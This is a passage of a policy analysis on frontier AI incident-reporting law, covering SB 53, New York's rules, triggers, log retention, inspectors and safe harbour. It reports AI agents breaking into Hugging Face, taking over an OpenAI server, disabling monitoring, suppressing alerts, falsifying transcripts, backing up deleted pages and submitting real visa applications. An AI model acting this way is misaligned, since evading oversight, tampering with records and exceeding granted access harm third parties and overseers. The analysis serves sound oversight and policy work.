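The guidance could still gain legal force through the states. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer may then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but breaks California law if it fails to meet it. New York has a similar provision and would also receive a copy of each report. Neither state appears to have designated anything yet, and the guidance would first have to set real reporting standards, including deadlines.

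### Enforcement so far

California's attorney general, the only official who can sue under SB 53, has opened an investigation. No lawsuit or fine under the law appears to have followed. A case over the Hugging Face break-in would face an obstacle, since the state's emergency office has said it was below the reporting threshold. A claim that a developer had broken its own framework or misled the public would avoid that problem, because neither claim depends on whether the incident was reportable.

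New York can't enforce its reporting duty until January. Its attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce it on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The European Commission does not appear to have fined anyone for failing to report an AI incident.

California has not published how many reports developers have filed, so no one outside government knows the total. The state's first yearly summary isn't due until 1 January 2027. It will combine and anonymise the incidents and leave out anything that could compromise trade secrets or security. With so few companies covered, it may contain very little. If the count is zero, readers won't be able to tell whether nothing serious happened, developers withheld reports, or the definition excluded what did happen. The last explanation is the most likely, given the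 known incidents of 2026.

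## Which reporting rules carry over from vehicles to frontier AI

A wider legal definition of an AI incident helps only if someone notices the incident. A street crash usually leaves witnesses and a police report, but an incident inside an AI company may leave only the company's own logs, which the AI agent involved may be able to alter. Some reporting rules that work for vehicles depend on evidence that nobody outside an AI company would have.

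A lawsuit gives a rough idea of how many AI incidents the public doesn't hear about. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is right, the public had heard of at most about a third of them. The share of all incidents is presumably lower, because OpenAI can't count those it never noticed. However, the figures come from only one side, and many of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor.

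### A trigger based on contact with other systems

NHTSA's crash-reporting trigger depends on whether a car hit something, regardless of fault. This idea carries over well to frontier AI because fault is even harder to settle when nobody fully understands why a model acted as it did. Companies also exploit triggers that leave room for interpretation. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's research on American data-breach laws, some of which exempted encrypted data. Companies used the exemption even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

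For an AI model, the closest equivalent to a vehicle collision is contact with somebody else's computer. A comparable rule would require a developer to report whenever one of its models entered, changed or sent something to another party's system without the owner's permission or against the developer's own limits. The rule would apply during training, testing and internal use as well as after release, and would not require evidence of harm.

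The Hugging Face break-in clearly meets this test. It would have met it even if Hugging Face had blocked the agents immediately, because the agents would still have sent stolen credentials to Hugging Face.

The visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted are a less obvious case. Anyone may fill in a form on the State Department's website, so the department arguably gave permission, but Anthropic had meant the model to use a practice copy. The second half of the trigger covers this. That half would not be enough alone, because a developer could then avoid reporting incidents by setting few limits on its models.

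The trigger doesn't cover the agents' takeover of an OpenAI server, because the server belonged to OpenAI. This gap is serious because OpenAI found the takeover on 5 July, six days before its agents entered Hugging Face. A second clause could close the gap by requiring a report when a model gains access its developer hadn't granted, or interferes with the developer's monitoring. With a 48-hour deadline, officials would have had a report by 7 July, the day OpenAI restarted its hacking tests, though they might not have understood it or acted on it. Under California's current 15-day limit, the report could have arrived as late as 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

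OpenAI has proposed a narrower trigger. On 21 August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" is useful, since it brings in attempts that fail. But both conditions have to hold, which leaves out a good deal:

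| Event | Two-clause trigger | OpenAI's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| Agents fill the German wiki with their own pages | Yes | Probably not, since the pages were public |
| A model sends visa applications to the real website | Yes | No |
| Agents take over a server inside OpenAI | Yes, under the second clause | No, since no third party's data was at risk |
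| A customer's shopping agent signs her up for a newsletter she didn't want (invented) | Yes | No |

OpenAI made its request two weeks before Reuters published the wiki story. The wording it proposed would have required a report on the incident that was already public, but probably not on the wiki incident.

The newsletter shows how the broader trigger could overwhelm a regulator with reports. If agents carried out 100 million tasks a day for customers and one in a million broke the rule, developers would have to file 100 reports a day. Reports from testing would be easier to handle, since even if all of OpenAI's 80 or so known cases had happened in one year, they would have averaged fewer than two a week.

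The federal crash rules separate severe crashes from minor ones, and an AI rule could do the same. A developer would report within 48 hours if a model got past a security control, used somebody else's credentials, gained new access, interfered with monitoring, or carried on after the owner tried to stop it. The developer would list other test incidents monthly and give only totals for minor mistakes in customers' use. The wiki incident would need a report within 48 hours because the agents made backup copies when the moderator deleted their pages. The visa applications would go in the monthly list. Developers would still have some discretion over the sorting, but a wrong choice would delay the details rather than hide the event altogether.

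### What the reform proposals disagree about

The policy research group GovAI thinks reporting should cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. In GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, victims, government evaluators and the companies themselves, although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. He also wants independent investigations of serious cases, a better way to trace an agent to its developer, and a rule that developers must plan fixes and have someone check that they carry them out. His main concern is that developers learn from incidents. The EU received a report about Hugging Face, but its rules didn't require an outside investigation or make OpenAI share the lessons with other developers.

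Near misses matter for learning because they are common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A system that collects only reports of harmful incidents would lose most of its evidence.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, prefers voluntary reporting of near misses. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues that broad definitions bury serious reports under trivial ones, and that companies will share fewer early warnings if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats against them, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for safety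 and security.

The Forum reports that the agreement's first year led to concrete improvements but gives no figures. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how companies implement and use the agreement. All four developers that acknowledged break-ins in 2026 belong to the Forum. Nothing public shows whether any of them warned the others before July that agents were getting onto the internet. Even if sharing works well, it informs rivals, not regulators, and the companies could use it to protect their common reputation.

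Voluntary reporting has also transferred poorly between industries. American railways copied aviation's confidential scheme, with NASA again collecting the reports, but Wei and Heim note that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left. They doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, because the developers compete fiercely and their staff have almost no unions to help run such a scheme. The Forum is right about the danger of too many reports, but a monthly list would deal with that without making near-miss reporting optional.

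California published its own recommendations on 18 November. *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they would shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and widen what developers must report. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) justifies the changes by citing dozens of recent escapes from test environments and the lack of federal oversight.

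The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) collects favourable reactions, so it isn't a fair sample of opinion. In it, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI praises the reporting proposals after a quick first read but warns that a lot depends on the law's detailed wording. The late changes to SB 53's definition support his warning. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised "full incident reporting".

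*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, makes a more cautious case for reform. It describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in bad rules if they act early but leave people exposed if they wait. The paper presents SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma because the law makes companies supply evidence that can guide later laws. That works only if reports of serious incidents reach the government, which the paper lists among the things California still has to ensure.

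### Early reports to several recipients

The rule requiring a short first report and later updates carries over almost unchanged. It may be more useful in AI, since a crashed car usually stops, while agents that have escaped a test may still be running elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum objects to deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause, because they produce unreliable reports. That is a good reason to limit the first report to which model was involved, what it did, which systems it touched and whether it has stopped. Updates should then be compulsory, which they are not in California or New York today.

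The reporting period should start when staff have reason to suspect an incident, which is slightly earlier than under New York's rule. An earlier start won't help with incidents that go unnoticed in the logs for months.

The practice of sending reports to several recipients is harder to apply to frontier AI. It exposed Cruise because the agencies had the video and compared their information. If a developer sends five agencies the same written summary of an internal test, all five have only one source. The agencies need the power to request the underlying logs and the freedom to share their findings with each other.

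The owner of any outside system should be among the first to hear about an incident, because that system's logs may contain an independent record. People outside the company can also fill other gaps. Wei and Heim describe a study estimating that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the American aviation regulator. Most reports came through one main system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total and added details to another 7%. AI has few such channels. When CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed the field, it found only two organisations actively collecting reports of AI incidents from the public.

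Sending reports to more recipients means more paperwork and more chances of a leak. A single point of contact would solve the paperwork problem. The US Coast Guard already runs one for chemical spills and other emergencies, and passes each report to the agencies that need it. The risk of leaks is a better reason to limit what each recipient gets than to have only one recipient. Wei and Heim warn that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might make them look bad. Having a second agency makes that harder.

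### Logs that an agent can't rewrite

The crash reporting order doesn't require carmakers to collect more data. It still works fairly well for robotaxis because the companies that run them want the data anyway, but an AI rule can't rely on developers to keep records voluntarily. GovAI recommends that the law specify what developers must preserve. The minimum would probably include agents' transcripts, their network connections, changes to their access rights, and a record of who saw each alert and what they decided.

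Developers would also have to store a copy of the records where agents can't reach it, because agents, unlike cars, can tamper with the records of what they did. METR had already found falsified transcripts from the July tests. The attorney general's complaint cites OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

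A duty to keep logs doesn't oblige anyone to read them. OpenAI's request to make monitoring compulsory would help, because it would reduce the benefit of not looking for incidents. But OpenAI's narrow definition of a serious incident weakens the duty, since a developer might monitor only for the events it would have to report.

Detailed logs are expensive to store, and those kept after a model's release contain customers' private conversations. Lawmakers could begin by requiring logs of training, testing and internal use, where most of the known incidents started and privacy is less of a problem. Companies may also reasonably fear keeping evidence that a court can later demand, but the rule has to overcome that incentive to avoid keeping records.

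### Inspectors

Road safety regulators rarely need inspectors to tell them that a crash happened, so vehicle reporting rules offer little for frontier AI regulators to copy. Nuclear power's resident inspectors and Gujarat's randomly assigned auditors are better models.

If an internal incident has a 5% chance of becoming public, and an inspector starts reviewing a random fifth of all test runs and spots every incident in them, the chance rises to 24%. For an incident that would cost the company $100 million once public, the extra penalty for hiding it needed to make reporting cheaper falls from $1,900 million to about $317 million. Lowering that penalty to $100 million would require the inspector to review nearly half the runs. Software could read far more transcripts than people can, an advantage over most older industries, but a model doing the reading may make mistakes or mislead its users.

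The inspector's independence matters as much as the sample. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies to get more work. According to Johnson, the state's recommendations call for licensing auditors, letting officials revoke the licences of those who aren't independent enough, and having the state consider assigning auditors itself. They also propose a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, which implies that the companies would keep paying them. That need not be a problem if the state picks the auditor and fixes the fee, as the researchers did in Gujarat. But Bullock notes that the recommendations leave the legislature to decide who selects the auditors and who pays them.

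The National Transportation Safety Board is a useful example for investigating AI incidents. Wei and Heim think companies are more willing to take part in its investigations because it can't punish anyone and because they get access to the findings. A similar body for AI would need the legal power to set its own questions, which METR lacked. The main obstacle is a shortage of people who understand AI systems and don't depend on AI companies for work or access.

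### Permission to operate

Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than its fines did, but frontier developers mostly don't need a permit to train or test a model. California's recommendations would give the state a power similar to revoking a permit. It could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, also welcomed a proposed power to require corrective action.

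Such a power could discourage reporting if officials used it carelessly. Suppose an incident would cost a developer $100 million if it became public, a hidden incident has a 20% chance of coming out, and a shutdown would cost another $1 billion. If officials order shutdowns only for concealment, reporting costs $100 million and hiding costs $220 million on average, so the developer reports. If they order one whenever they learn of an incident, reporting costs $1.1 billion while hiding still costs $220 million on average, so the developer hides it.

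The state can't promise to leave a model running because its developer reported an incident honestly, since the model may still be dangerous. It could suspend only the dangerous activity, such as hacking tests with internet access, and keep broader suspensions for developers that hide incidents. California's DMV now has similar options short of full suspension for robotaxis.

The current fines don't apply to companies with revenue below $500 million, so smaller developers need separate attention. AVERI, an auditing nonprofit whose response is also in the governor's collection, agrees with the recommendation to treat a company as large if it spends enough on AI research, whatever its revenue. That would cover a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet.

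### Employees as the missing witnesses

Employees may be the only people who see an incident inside an AI company, so whistleblower protections have to partly replace the bystanders and police reports that reveal vehicle crashes. California's recommendations would extend these protections to contractors, like the one who exposed Tokyo Electric's false records, and to former employees, who may speak up only after they have left.

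The protection should also cover all staff, not only those who work on safety. Legal protection may not be enough, because Wei and Heim note that people fear exposure even in anonymous systems, and in a small research team colleagues can often guess who talked. Companies will reasonably worry about employees leaking model secrets, but reporting to a regulator through a secure channel carries much less of that risk than talking to a journalist.

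### How much to publish

NHTSA publishes a record of each reported crash. According to CalMatters, California exempts AI incident reports from public-records requests but shares them, possibly redacted, with legislators and the governor. Neither approach suits AI very well, because full publication would discourage reports of incidents that nobody else can see, and near-total secrecy keeps outsiders from noticing omissions.

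As a compromise, the regulator could publish a brief entry for each serious incident and keep the technical account confidential. The entry would name the developer, the type of event, and the dates when the incident happened, when staff detected it and when the regulator received the report. These dates would show whether a company was slow to detect the incident or slow to report it. They would also make rankings of developers a little fairer, since a developer that finds many incidents within days probably has better monitoring than one that finds a few after months. The regulator could publish near misses without naming the developers, to encourage them to report.

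### The dispute over safe harbour

Candid reports help engineers prevent the next incident, but they also help plaintiffs and prosecutors, as Hoefer pointed out. The Frontier Model Forum argues that sharing information soon loses its value if companies fear penalties or liability. GovAI recommends a trial of safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.

Lawyers for other AI developers could easily conclude from California's lawsuit against OpenAI that publishing less is safer. The complaint uses OpenAI's own publications against it, including the October disclosure about agents disabling their monitoring. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and pointed to its technical report and the outside investigation it had allowed.

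California's account differs. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas largely with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, OpenAI disclosed only what it chose to, and protecting it for those disclosures would have rewarded it for being selective. No court has ruled on either account.

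Broad immunity would also have prevented Bonta from arguing that OpenAI ignored warning signs before the break-in. Victims could lose compensation, and a developer could run a reckless test knowing that promptly reporting any incident would protect it from liability. Broad immunity for self-reported pollution seems to have had a similar effect in some American states.

One compromise would prevent a developer's incident report from being used against it in court, but still let plaintiffs prove the same events from logs and witnesses. The developer would lose this protection if it reported late, left out a material fact or failed to send updates. Regulators could still order the developer to stop a dangerous test.

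Civil penalties may have little effect on whether a developer hides a serious incident, because they may be only a small part of its loss. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender profits and change its practices.

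The case for protection is stronger for near misses. They leave no victims to compensate, and outsiders are unlikely to discover them. Wei and Heim also found a consensus in the research literature that people who report their own near misses shouldn't be punished. A trial of protected reporting could start with near misses. If reports rose, an inspector could sample developers' logs to check whether they were reporting a larger share of their near misses or having more of them.

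### Cost, secrets and moving abroad

The first objection to wider reporting is often its cost. If OpenAI had filed 80 reports in a year and each had taken 40 hours, the work would have totaled 3,200 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. That is a small expense for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. Searching logs and paying for outside investigations would cost more, which is a reason to reserve full investigations for serious cases. The regulator's costs may be the harder problem. As the Frontier Model Forum points out, receiving a report doesn't give an agency the capacity to act on it. A state office without enough technical staff could fail to act on a warning like the one OpenAI had on 5 July.

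Developers also worry about trade secrets. An incident report can usually describe what a model did, and to which systems, without explaining how the company built or trained it. Where that isn't possible, the developer can mark the sensitive words and justify keeping each one confidential. Somebody has to check those justifications promptly, or developers may withhold nearly all their incident descriptions from the public, as Tesla has done with its crash narratives.

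Security-sensitive detail is a more serious concern, because an exact account of a break-in can teach others to repeat it. Wei and Heim distinguish safety incidents, whose lessons need to spread, from security incidents, where details of an unrepaired flaw can be dangerous. AI break-ins are often both. The first report could therefore state that a model exploited a flaw without explaining how, while the developer tells the software's maker privately. In July, OpenAI privately told the maker the day after it found the server takeover. The full explanation could follow once a repair was available, so the regulator wouldn't hold a collection of working attacks that hackers could steal.

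Finally, strict rules might drive development abroad, though a company that still wanted American and European customers would gain little by moving, because lawmakers can apply the reporting duty to any company that offers a model in their market. OpenAI is based in San Francisco and still reported to the European Commission. A duty tied to the market works less well for models used only internally, since a developer could train and test them in a country with no reporting rule and never offer them for sale. Lawmakers could require any developer selling in their market to report incidents involving its unreleased models too, wherever it tests them, but they would have trouble inspecting the logs without the other country's help.
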